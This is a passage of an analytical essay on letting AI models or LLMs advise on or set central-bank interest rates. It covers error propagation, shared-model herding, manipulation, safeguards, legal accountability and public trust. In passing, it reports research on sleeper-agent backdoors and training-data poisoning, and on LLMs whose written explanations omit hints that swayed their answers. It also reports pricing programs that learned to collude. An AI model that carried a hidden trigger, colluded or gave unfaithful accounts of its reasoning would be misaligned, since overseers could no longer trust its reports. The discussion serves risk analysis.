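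These experiments studied rule-breaking and coding style, so they don't show that an LLM recommends a different interest rate when its vote doesn't count. The team can easily check for this by running the same data with and without a sentence saying that the vote is binding. If the recommended rates differ, the silent record is a poor guide to real use. Matching rates would be inconclusive, because the LLM may not have treated the vote as binding despite the sentence. A model like the ECB's forest receives only numbers, so it cannot detect that it is being tested.

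People may have the same weakness. Members of the US shadow committee never had to defend a recession that their advice had caused, which may have made it easier for them to ask for money growth ten points lower.

### When the vote starts to count

Romer compares her reading of the shadow committee's record to the film *Groundhog Day*, because she treats each meeting as Anna Schwartz's first day in charge of the Fed. The record shows what the committee would have done next, given the economy the Fed had produced. Romer says it can't show how the economy would have developed if monetarists had run policy from 1973 onwards. A parallel run has the same limit, because the machine votes eight times a year on an economy shaped by the real committee's decisions rather than its own.

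A silent trial also misses the reactions of lenders, employers and unions. When the Reserve Bank of Australia unexpectedly cut its rate in February 2015, the dollar and share prices swung sharply. A silent machine vote for the same cut would have moved neither, so the trial would have recorded the decision but not its effects. A central bank's wording has effects too. In the June 2026 round of the Australian shadow board, Mariano Kulish argued that investors had read the Reserve Bank's last statement as a sign of a pause, and that this had loosened financial conditions and undone part of the earlier rate rises. He wanted a rise to 4.60% and an explicit promise of more. A machine can draft such a promise during a trial, but lenders and unions won't change mortgage rates or wage claims in response.

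If the machine's votes were published, traders would react to some extent, but they would treat the votes as a clue to what the committee might do. They would behave differently if the machine set the rate, and those with a copy of the model could work out its next decision in advance. The forecasts would then have to account for how people respond to the machine itself, and the silent trial would contain no examples of that response.

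## How a machine's error would spread through the financial system

If a machine set the interest rate, its mistakes would change what banks, governments and households pay to borrow, whereas a wrong vote in a silent trial affects nobody. For example, the machine might cut the Fed's range by 50 basis points when the right decision was to hold it at 3.75–4%.

### From the overnight rate to the mortgage

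Overnight rates would fall by nearly the full half point within a day or two. The Fed pays banks interest on the balances they keep with it, so a bank has little reason to lend to another at a much lower rate. When the Fed lowers the rate it pays, market rates follow, even if every banker thinks the cut is a mistake.

The yield on a two-year government bond is roughly the average overnight rate that investors expect over those two years. If the Fed cuts its rate by 50 basis points and investors expect it to reverse the cut after three months, the yield falls by only about 6 basis points (50 × 3/24). If they expect the lower rate to last, the yield falls by 50, and if they expect more cuts, it falls further. Yields on longer-term bonds can even rise after a cut, because investors who fear inflation want a higher return. Between September 2024 and January 2025, the Fed cut its rate by one percentage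 point, while Freddie Mac's average rate for new 30-year US mortgages rose from about 6.1% to 7%.

According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), UK government bond yields rose between July and November 2026 mainly because investors expected higher policy rates. In France, fiscal and political worries contributed more. A machine's error would therefore reach British borrowers largely through what investors expect it to decide later.

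Many British borrowers fix their mortgage rate for two or five years. If a mistaken half-percentage-point rise feeds fully into fixed rates, someone who fixes a £200,000 loan for five years that week will pay about £1,000 a year extra for the whole term, even if the central bank soon reverses the rise. A mistaken cut of the same size saves the borrower the same amount at the expense of lenders and savers.

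Banks can lose from a mistaken rate cut and again from its reversal. The cut lowers their income from variable-rate loans, while many deposits already pay so little that banks can't lower the interest on them much. When yields go back up, any bonds the banks bought in the meantime lose value. As a hypothetical example, suppose a bank holds bonds worth three times its capital, and their price falls by 6% for each percentage point that yields rise. A half-point rise then costs the bank 9% of its capital, and other banks with similar bonds take similar losses on the same day.

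The exchange rate moves too. In textbook theory, if dollar deposits pay half a point less for a year, the dollar falls by about 0.5% immediately and then recovers over the year. Actual exchange rates follow this theory poorly, but a weaker currency does raise import prices, and it can do so before cheaper loans have much effect on spending.

An error at a single firm spreads much less than an error in a central bank's policy rate. On 1 August 2012 a botched software update at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, caused about four million unintended share trades in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $400 million. Its owners bore the loss, the traders on the other side gained, and the rest of the market carried on. When a central bank sets the wrong rate, no rival institution offers the correct one, and the error pushes every borrower and lender in the country in the same direction. However,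 the central bank can reverse its decision at the next meeting, before most of the effect has reached the economy, whereas Knight couldn't take back its trades.

### Four ways to be wrong

The damage depends on how long the error lasts and how easily people can see it. Four kinds of error differ in this respect:

- a single bad step;
- a small bias that returns at every meeting;
- a failure because the economy has changed character;
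- corrupted or manipulated data.

A single mistaken rate decision does little harm if the central bank corrects it quickly. In 1999 the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee published model estimates of the effects of raising its policy rate by one percentage point for a year. The largest fall in output was 0.2–0.35%, after about five quarters, and the largest fall in inflation was 0.2–0.4 percentage points, after about nine. A half-point error corrected at the next meeting, an eighth of a year later, would be half as large and last an eighth as long. It would change output by about 0.01–0.02% and inflation by about 0.01–0.02 percentage points, assuming that the effects shrink in proportion and that nobody takes the error as a signal about future rates.

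Human committees have made errors of this size. The ECB raised its main rate from 1% to 1.5% in April and July 2011, because higher oil and food prices had pushed inflation above its target. By December it had reversed both rises. Many economists count them among the ECB's worst decisions, since the euro area was heading into a recession. The British estimate implies that they should have reduced output by less than 0.1%. So either the debt crisis caused nearly all the damage, or the rises hurt confidence in indebted governments more than a model of normal times can capture.

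A small bias is dangerous because it adds up. Suppose the right policy is to hold, but a machine cuts by 25 basis points at each of four meetings. After half a year the rate is 100 basis points too low. Even if the machine makes no further errors, it starts every later meeting from the wrong rate.

Over the first year, the rate is too low by an average of 81 basis points, or (25 + 50 + 75 + 5 × 100) / 8. Scaling the 1999 estimates to that error puts output 0.16–0.28% too high after about five quarters and inflation 0.16–0.33 points too high after nine. By then the rate has been a point too low for all of the second year as well, which will add another 0.2–0.4 points to inflation a year later, more than has appeared so far. To offset the second year's error alone, the central bank would have to keep its rate a point above normal for a year, which would lower output by 0.2–0.35%. The Reserve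 Bank of Australia has published a larger estimate of the effect on output, 0.5–0.75% over two years for a one-point change in the rate.

Inflation data might not reveal such a bias for decades. Official year-ahead projections of core inflation in the euro area had a typical error of 0.68 points. If a machine's forecasts had the same typical error but were 0.3 points too low on average, the central bank would need about (2.8 × 0.68 / 0.3)², or 40, independent forecasts to tell the bias from chance. (The 2.8 sets the same standard of proof as in the trial of machine votes.) Comparing the machine's recommended rates with those of a separate team would be much faster. If the machine's rate was lower at four meetings in a row, the bank would have a reason to investigate after six months, though the team could be the one that is wrong.

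The errors add up to a full point only if the machine gets the change in the rate wrong each time. If it instead calculates the level of the rate from a formula whose neutral rate is 25 basis points too low, the rate stays 25 basis points too low. A machine that responds to inflation also corrects part of its mistake. If it raises the rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation, as in Taylor's formula, 0.3 points of excess inflation make it restore 45 of the missing 100 basis points.

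When the economy changes, the machine's response to new data may be wrong. The Lucas critique describes one way this happens. The large statistical models of the 1960s contained a trade-off between inflation and unemployment that broke down once policymakers tried to exploit it. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, expect a modern neural network to do much better than those models, because it can learn from the many policy changes that central banks have made since. But letting a machine set interest rates would be a new policy, and they add that learning from past changes doesn't help with a policy nobody has tried.

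Wrong data can mislead even a good model. In June 2025 Britain's Office for National Statistics said that faulty vehicle-tax figures had made April's inflation rate 0.1 points too high. Taylor's formula would then have given a policy rate 15 basis points too high. Honest mistakes like this one are usually small and soon found, but an attacker can choose how large an error to introduce and when. Danielsson and Uthemann describe how someone could feed false data into a model's training. They also cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until they receive a special instruction. A long record of good forecasts cannot rule out this kind of tampering, because the model forecasts well until the instruction arrives.

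### When banks and the central bank share a model

A central bank's errors are easier to catch if private banks and investors disagree with it. Danielsson and Uthemann think this disagreement could disappear. Few firms have the money, data and specialists that advanced models need, so a handful of suppliers may end up selling the same analysis to banks and to the authorities that oversee them. Each supplier's model is likely to represent the financial system in a single way, so its customers would share the same blind spots, and an authority that uses the same model may miss the mistakes it leads banks to make. Danielsson and Uthemann's paper is mainly about financial supervision, but the argument also applies to inflation forecasts.

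Suppose the central bank's machine forecasts inflation one point too low. If private forecasters' errors are typically the same size as the machine's and have a correlation of 0.2 with them, the private forecasts will be about 0.2 points too low on average. The central bank will see a gap of about 0.8 points and have reason to check its forecast. If the correlation is 0.9, the gap will be only about 0.1 points, and the private forecasts will seem to confirm the machine's. Bond prices would do little to reveal the error, because traders who use the same model would build it into the prices.

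Similar programs can also make a market fall further. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of US shares lost almost 23% in one day. Many large investors were trying to limit their losses with portfolio insurance, a program that sold share futures whenever prices fell. Each round of selling lowered prices and triggered the next. These programs don't fully explain the crash, because shares also fell steeply in countries where hardly anyone used them, though Danielsson and Uthemann name them as the reason. Gennotte and Leland (1990), whom they cite, explained how a modest amount of automatic selling could do so much damage. Other investors couldn't tell it from selling by people who had bad news, so they lowered their own estimates of what shares were worth. A machine's mistaken rate cut could mislead investors in the same way if they concluded that the central bank had seen a recession coming.

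Traders with a copy of the machine could work out its next decision. Central banks try hard to be predictable, and Kydland and Prescott's case for a rule depends on the public knowing it, but predictability becomes harmful when traders can change the machine's inputs. If the machine gave a weight of 0.2 to the rate implied by futures prices, anyone who pushed that rate down by 25 basis points would lower its decision by 5. A publicity campaign might work too, since the agents in the simulated FOMC moved by about 10 basis points when all of them heard the president's demand. A standard futures contract on the Fed's rate gains or loses about $42 per basis point, so a trader with 10,000 contracts could make around $4 million from a move of 10. The danger is limited because manipulation is illegal and pushing prices costs money, but it remains.

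Danielsson and Uthemann expect firms to tune their models to any test that regulators announce. They note that, before 2008, the reported capital of banks that later failed gave no sign of trouble. They suggest leaving some of the test's design vague. A central bank can't easily do that with its interest-rate rule, because hiding more of the rule makes it harder to game but also gives people less reason to believe that the bank will stick to it.

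### What researchers have measured

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested whether LLMs follow the crowd by repeating classic herding experiments with LLM agents in place of people. In a standard version, a share is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader privately receives a hint that is right 70% of the time. The traders act one after another, and the price adjusts to what earlier trades imply. After two purchases, the price is about 84. A trader who then receives a hint that the share is worth 0 should value it at 70 and sell, while one who follows the crowd buys.

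In Hansen and Lee's experiment, LLM agents made the rational choice 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for people, according to Blockworks' *Thursday Links*. The agents relied mainly on their own hints, which suggests that AI advice could make bubbles less common. But they could also herd when told to maximise profit. In comments on *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Liu stresses that AI could increase or reduce herding, and that it isn't clear whether herding makes markets less stable.

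These experiments give each agent its own hint, so they don't test the main danger of a shared model. Agents that pass Hansen and Lee's test perfectly could still all sell at once if their hints came from the same model. If eleven traders follow independent hints that are each right 70% of the time, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 8%. If all eleven get the same hint from one model, the chance is 30%, even though none of them copies anyone else.

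Evidence from real markets is limited. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, surveyed its members in early 2025, and only a few of the 28 respondents collected data on whether AI makes markets move together. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) found "little empirical evidence" that such effects influence market outcomes, and no direct measure of them. It suggests counting how many institutions use each popular model. It also mentions a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), which links ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, price swings and trading costs. If that result holds up, enough traders already use ChatGPT for an outage to affect the market.

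The International Monetary Fund reported in October 2024 that funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds took more than a year. The AI funds traded even more in the market turmoil of March 2020. This evidence covers a small group of funds and doesn't show that AI deepened the market's fall.

Theorists disagree even about the direction of the effect. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) discusses two other models from 2026. In Meng and Chen's model, risk grows faster than the share of investors who use AI. In Qiu and Han's, AI traders seem to disagree in calm times but converge under stress, because they represent the market in similar ways. If Qiu and Han are right, a central bank that found its model differed from the banks' models in a quiet year could wrongly expect them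 to differ in the next crisis. *Algorithmic Intermediation* concludes that similar forecast errors can have opposite effects in different conditions.

The Bank of England's warnings are mostly about the future. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, said in June 2026 that AI trading agents could make prices swing more if they reacted in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that such agents might also collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Some laboratory evidence supports his warning. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020), which Danielsson and Uthemann cite, pricing programs told only to maximise profit quickly learned to keep prices high together.

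The Bank's closest example of the problem is in its November report, which says that hedge funds with similar strategies had borrowed heavily to trade government bonds, and that their sales helped to push up French yields. This supports the idea that similar behaviour amplifies price moves. But the case didn't involve AI, so it doesn't show that shared AI models cause such behaviour. The stress also hardly spread to other markets.

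### What the safeguards would cost

The simplest safeguard is a cap on each rate change. A limit of 25 basis points a meeting, for example, would halve a mistaken 50-basis-point cut. But it would also have blocked the Fed's 75-basis-point rises of 2022 and its 100-basis-point cut of March 2020. Between March and December 2022, the Fed raised its rate by 4.25 percentage points over seven meetings, and the cap would have allowed only 1.75. The Fed would have reached its eventual peak of 5.25–5.5% in September 2024, when it actually began cutting, rather than in July 2023.

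During the first year, the capped rate would have averaged about 1.4 percentage points below the actual one. By the 1999 estimates, that would have made inflation 0.3–0.6 points higher two years later. Halving a 50-basis-point mistake that lasts for one meeting prevents an error of 25 basis points for an eighth of a year, so the cap would have to halve about 45 such mistakes to make up for one episode like 2022. This calculation takes the Fed's actual path as correct, and a committee that knew about the cap might have started raising rates earlier. The cap also would not stop a machine from wrongly cutting by 25 basis points at meeting after meeting.

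A better design would let the machine move the rate on its own by up to 25 basis points at any one meeting and 50 over any four, with a committee vote for anything larger. That would have allowed the big moves of 2020 and 2022, and it would stop the drift in the earlier example at 50 basis points instead of 100. But the committee would make only the most difficult decisions, without the practice of making ordinary ones.

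Regulators recommend something similar for private firms. The FSB's final guidance of October 2026 advises firms to decide, based on risk, when an AI agent must ask for human approval, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

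Requiring a committee to approve a machine's interest-rate proposal adds almost no delay, because the committee decides eight times a year and has weeks to consider the proposal. The usual objection to human approval is that it is too slow for AI agents, which can take hundreds of steps towards a goal. The FSB's draft suggested that another AI agent might have to help monitor them, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports that Breeden considers it unrealistic to have a person check everything agents do.

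Members may still approve whatever the machine proposes. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that officials come to trust a system that is usually right, and that it may present them with a choice between a sensible option and a disastrous one. In its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the FSB, the consultancy MSP Advisory says that if institutions also share the tools they use to check their models, the checks can all fail together. Members of a rate-setting committee should therefore write down the rate they favour before they see the machine's proposal, and their staff should use a different model from the machine's.

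The machine's influence also depends on what happens when the committee rejects its proposal. Suppose the median member wants a rise of 25 basis points, and a rejection leaves the rate unchanged. If the machine proposes 45, a majority may accept it, because 45 is only 20 away from what the median member wants and no change is 25 away. The rise is then nearly twice what the committee would have chosen. Letting members amend the proposal removes this power, but then the committee sets the rate and the machine only advises.

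The last safeguard is a way to return to the ordinary process. An exchange can halt trading when programs go wrong, but a central bank can't suspend its interest rate, and leaving it unchanged is also a decision. Danielsson and Uthemann fear that authorities will eventually become too dependent on AI to switch it off. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, has argued that "credible points of intervention" must come before formal regulation of AI, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. Scheduled rate-setting meetings already provide such points, as long as people are ready to take over.

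The central bank would have to decide in advance what would return the decision to the committee, such as a corrupted data feed or a gap of more than 50 basis points between the machine and an independent model. It would also need a prepared statement, because if it raises the rate by half a point without explanation, investors may expect further rises when it is only correcting last month's cut. The committee would have to rehearse too, and could do so by setting the rate without the machine at one meeting a year, chosen at random and announced to staff only a few days ahead. To be ready, the bank would have to keep a full forecasting staff and an informed committee all year, so handing the decision to the machine would save very little money.

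## Who explains and answers for a machine's decision

Even if a central bank kept its full staff and committee in reserve, someone would have to defend the machine's ordinary decisions. Central banking laws already limit what a machine could do, because they name the people who may set the interest rate and the legislatures that may question them.

### What the law assumes about members

The table summarises the main rules in the Federal Reserve Act, the Bank of England Act 1998 and the ECB's statute, which is part of the EU treaties.

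| | Fed | Bank of England | ECB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The president nominates governors and the Senate confirms them. Reserve Bank directors choose the Reserve Bank presidents, with the Board's approval. | The Crown appoints the governor and deputies, the finance minister appoints the outside members, and the governor appoints the chief economist. | EU leaders appoint the six Executive Board members. Each euro country appoints the governor of its own central bank. |
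| Grounds for dismissal | The president can remove a governor only "for cause". | Long absence, bankruptcy, or being unable or unfit to do the job | Serious misconduct, or no longer meeting the conditions for the job |
| Duty to explain | The chair testifies to Congress twice a year, and the Fed must record votes and the reasons for its decisions. | The Bank must publish its decisions and minutes that show how members voted. | The ECB reports every year to the European Parliament, where its president presents the report. |

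None of these laws mentions machines, but all of them were written for human members. Fed governors take an oath of office. The ECB's board members must be citizens of an EU country and have recognised standing in monetary or banking matters. Members of its Governing Council must vote in person or by teleconference.

Central banks can use a machine forecaster as a staff tool without a new law, because they choose their own forecasting methods. A committee can also invite an independent challenger under its existing powers. Legislators would need a new law only to force a committee to accept a challenger. In November 2015 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have imposed a similar requirement, making the Fed publish a formula for its interest rate, compare it with a version of Taylor's rule and explain the differences. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, opposed the bill,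 and it never became law.

A machine that voted on the committee or replaced it would need new legislation in the United States and Britain, and at the ECB it would need the agreement of every EU country. The new law would also have to state who may alter the machine. Governors are protected from dismissal so that a president can't get lower rates by replacing them, and that protection would not work if the president could order a new version of the model instead.

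A committee might try to avoid all this by always voting for the machine's recommendation. In England that could be unlawful, because a public body must use the discretion that the law gives it. In 1970 a court quashed a housing minister's refusal to allow gravel digging on farmland, because he had in effect left the decision to the agriculture minister. The case shows that a decision isn't necessarily the committee's just because its members voted for it. Still, judges would be reluctant to interfere with an interest rate, and it would be hard to prove that members had stopped thinking for themselves.

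### Why an interest rate needs reasons

A single decision reveals little about what a central bank will do next. Suppose inflation rises by 0.2 points, unemployment falls by 0.2 points, and the machine raises its rate by 25 basis points. It may have responded only to the rise in inflation or only to the fall in unemployment, moving the rate by 1.25 points for each point of change. If inflation and unemployment both rise by 0.2 points next time, a machine that responds only to inflation will raise the rate by another 25 basis points, while one that responds only to unemployment will cut it by 25. A bank pricing a two-year loan today needs to know which rule the machine follows.

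Monetary policy works largely through people's expectations about the future. Ehrmann (2024), in a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference, argues that it therefore needs public trust to keep inflation expectations steady and to make statements about future interest rates effective.

Investors could do without reasons for each decision if the central bank published the machine's formula or model and accepted the risk of manipulation. Legislators would still need reasons because they have to judge whether a decision served the goals set in law, and an outcome two years later is poor evidence of that.

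### Robinson's objection

In a speech to central bankers on 11 March 2024, Edward Robinson, the chief economist of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, said that LLMs were "not yet capable of providing credible explanations for their own predictions" (Robinson 2024, *Modelling Approaches At Central Banks*). He also called AI models fragile, because small changes in their settings or prompts can change their output. He thought they couldn't yet replace structural models because they lacked a clear picture of how the economy works, and he recommended using the two together. He was discussing AI as a forecasting tool, not whether it should vote on interest rates.

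His evidence was that LLMs made mistakes in mathematics and failed a well-known logic puzzle when researchers changed its wording. This part of the argument is now weaker. Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me* that, by early 2026, models trained to reason step by step dominated benchmarks in mathematics and science. But a model that can solve a puzzle may still give a false account of how it reached its answer.

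Young tested this on 12 models with freely available weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), using 498 multiple-choice questions. In the prompt, he hinted at one answer, for example by suggesting that the user favoured it. When a hint changed a model's answer, he checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. It did so in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. Earlier tests cited by Young found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

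A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. A central bank that published only the machine's final statement would therefore lose most of the useful evidence. If a president's public demand moved the machine's rate, as it did in the simulated FOMC, a statement that attributed the move entirely to inflation would mislead its readers. Young's percentages are rough, though, because different ways of classifying the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

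### Can an explanation predict the next decision?

An explanation is enough for markets if it helps them predict what a model will do next, even if it doesn't describe everything that happened inside the model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' explanations help with such predictions. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and then changed one or two details of each case. Other LLMs predicted each model's answer to the changed case, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it.

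The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, for example, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11% and 36.5%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model has some access to its own reasons.

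But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the new answer wrong. For the leading models the figure was about 7%. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes. If 7% of a central bank's statements were equally misleading, the chance of at least one such statement in a year with eight meetings would be 44% (1 − 0.93⁸). None of the questions concerned interest rates, so the figure for a central bank could be quite different.

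Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, studied a task closer to a central bank's work. They had Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, read news articles and predict whether the news in each would raise or lower 14 economic variables. A second network split the model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, such as monetary policy or company debt, and the researchers calculated how much each concept contributed to the prediction. They then asked the model to divide 100 points among the same concepts by importance.

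The two accounts had no significant correlation for four of the 14 variables, including the interest rate on three-month US government debt, which closely follows the policy rate. The paper's summary calls the mismatch stark, but the match was substantial for some other variables. The comparison uses averages over many months, so it can't show whether any single explanation was true. The internal measurements are also estimates, which may cause some of the disagreement.

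The model also wrongly predicted that the three-month rate would rise during the 2008 crisis, explaining that frightened investors would move into safe government debt. Such buying lowers the rate, so the explanation contradicted the prediction. It also left out the central bank's rate cuts. When the researchers strengthened the model's concept of central-bank bond buying, the model predicted a fall and its explanation included the central bank. An economist reading the original explanation would have noticed the error at once, so even a flawed explanation can help people find mistakes.

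In the same study, Chen and colleagues told the model to be more risk-averse and offered it two projects with identical risk, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million. When the instruction was strong enough, the model chose the $7 million project. The instruction had also weakened concepts the model needed to value projects. A legislature that told an LLM to give more weight to inflation might also change other parts of its behaviour without knowing which.

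A correct forecast doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026), the stated rule failed to match the data in 14 of 20 tasks. In ten of those the predictions were also wrong, so the model may have accurately described a bad rule it was using. The other four are more worrying, because the predictions were good but the explanation was still wrong. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research showing that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, but that models often keep writing long after they have settled on one.

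Robinson's conclusion is therefore sounder than the evidence he gives for it. An LLM's explanation usually contains useful information, but nobody can tell from the text alone whether a particular one is misleading. For its forest, which is a statistical model, the ECB can instead calculate how much each indicator contributed to the forecast. But Robinson cites research showing that explanations of this kind can differ between deep-learning models that vary only in arbitrary settings.

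### Committee minutes are imperfect too

People also give false reasons without knowing it. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

Committee members may also hide reasons they know. The FOMC's minutes don't name the speakers, so readers can't tell which reasons lay behind each vote. Publishing full transcripts doesn't completely solve this problem. Meade and Stasavage (2008) found that members became less willing to voice disagreement after the Fed began releasing transcripts in the 1990s, five years after each meeting. Demanding that a machine give a perfect account of its reasons would be unfair, since no committee gives one.

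A machine is easier to check than a committee member in one respect. An auditor could rerun its decision a thousand times overnight, changing one figure or one sentence of the input each time. Nobody can rerun the October 2026 meeting with unemployment at 4.4% instead of 4.2% to see whether Kevin Warsh would have voted differently. The central bank could publish the machine's results in a table showing what it would have done with higher inflation, fewer jobs or no message from the president. Such a table might be more useful than minutes for predicting the machine's decisions.

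No test can make a machine answerable for its decisions. A committee member who gives Congress a bad explanation can lose standing, face another hearing or fail to get a second term, but these penalties don't apply to a model. The law could make a named official responsible for the machine's vote, but if the official could change the vote, it would be the official's own, and if not, the official would have to defend a decision he or she didn't control.

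If a machine only advises, the committee members who accept or reject its advice still answer for their votes. If it replaced the committee, the people who chose its goals and approved the model could answer for the design. They could explain why they gave unemployment a certain weight, but perhaps not why the interest rate rose in a particular month.

### Rules that central banks write for others

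Bank regulators already have detailed guidance on models that nobody fully understands. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026, replacing SR 11-7, a letter from 2011. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under it, experts who are independent enough to be objective, and influential enough to get changes made, should examine each important model, normally before the bank first uses it. Afterwards the bank should compare the model's output with what happened and watch for signs that the model is getting worse. A bank that uses a model before the review is complete should consider limiting its use, and should do new analysis if it uses a model for a new purpose.

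By these standards, a good record as a staff tool wouldn't qualify a machine to vote, since voting is a new purpose. The published record of the ECB's forest model for 2025 wouldn't count as an independent review either, because two of its developers helped write it.

The guidance is not binding, and a bank won't face criticism merely for departing from it. It also excludes generative AI, including LLMs, and AI agents because they are new and changing rapidly. So it would cover a model like the ECB's forest if a commercial bank used one, but not a simulated committee of LLMs. The regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative AI and AI agents, according to the consultancy KPMG (2026).

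Britain's equivalent is SS1/23, a statement by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. It too requires independent validation, along with a list of all models and plans for restricting those that perform badly. Most relevant here, it requires a named senior manager to take overall responsibility for managing the risks from models.

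Neither document applies to the central bank that issued it. The Fed has a unit that independently checks the models it uses to stress-test commercial banks. Neither the Fed nor the Bank of England has published a comparable rule for the models behind its interest-rate decisions, though either may have an internal one. Bernanke's one-off review did much of this checking for the Bank of England.

Central banks have begun to write their own guidance on using AI. BIS's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025) comes from a group representing the central banks of the United States, Canada and five Latin American countries. It recommends ten steps, including a committee with members from different fields, a register of AI tools, and regular monitoring and reporting of incidents. It warns that opaque models make it hard to show the reasoning behind a decision, and says that central banks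 new to AI are often safer using it only for non-critical internal processes, which do not include setting interest rates.

Joachim Nagel, president of the German Bundesbank and a member of the ECB's Governing Council, takes a similar view. In his speech *AI and the future of central banking* (9 December 2025), he said that AI complements the work of the bank's employees and "does not replace expert knowledge". The Bundesbank's machine-learning models do not always beat traditional ones, he said, and a central bank depends on transparency and credibility, which are harder to maintain with models that are difficult to understand. He was speaking about staff and did not discuss whether a machine could vote. He does let AI influence how he explains policy. According to Reuters' *Bundesbank chief uses AI to check dovish-hawkish balance in speeches* (2025), he uses it to check how his speeches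 will come across, and some investment banks use LLMs to search the same speeches for clues about the next decision.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the machine belongs to an outside company. The BIS report warns that a central bank with only one or a few suppliers has little bargaining power, can't adapt the technology to its own needs and may be helpless if the supplier fails. A foreign supplier's government might also restrict the service during a dispute. Under the American guidance, banks should validate models they buy, even when the seller keeps the code secret. But Chen and colleagues could examine their model's internal activity only because Google had released its weights. With an open model, a central bank can also keep an exact copy of the version used for each decision, although it may have to accept a weaker model.

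### Would the public trust it?

There appears to be no published survey or experiment on public trust in interest rates set by AI or with its advice. The closest evidence is an experiment on other decisions. Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, showed 2,100 people in Hungary hypothetical decisions about medical diagnoses, hiring, transport and financial investments. Some participants read that people had been involved, and others that the decision relied on automated AI. According to a summary in RECENS's *New publication by Ferenc Orbán and Ádám Stefkovics* (2025), participants trusted decisions more when people were involved, except in decisions about investments.

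It isn't clear which of these an interest-rate decision resembles. Like investing, it involves money and forecasts, but investors choose their adviser and can leave, whereas nobody can opt out of the policy rate. The answer matters because trust can affect interest rates. AAP's *How trust in the RBA could help keep interest rates low* reports a Reserve Bank of Australia study that found higher trust in the bank causes people to expect lower inflation. When expectations stay low, the bank may not have to raise its rate as far after an inflationary shock. A machine that people distrusted might therefore have to set higher rates than a committee to achieve the same inflation.

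A central bank could test this cheaply before changing anything. It could describe the same rate rise to several thousand people, telling some that a committee had chosen it, others that a machine had advised the committee, and the rest that a machine had decided alone. It could then ask everyone what inflation they expected in one year and in three years. It should also repeat the experiment with a decision that turned out badly, because people may forgive a committee's mistake more readily than a machine's.
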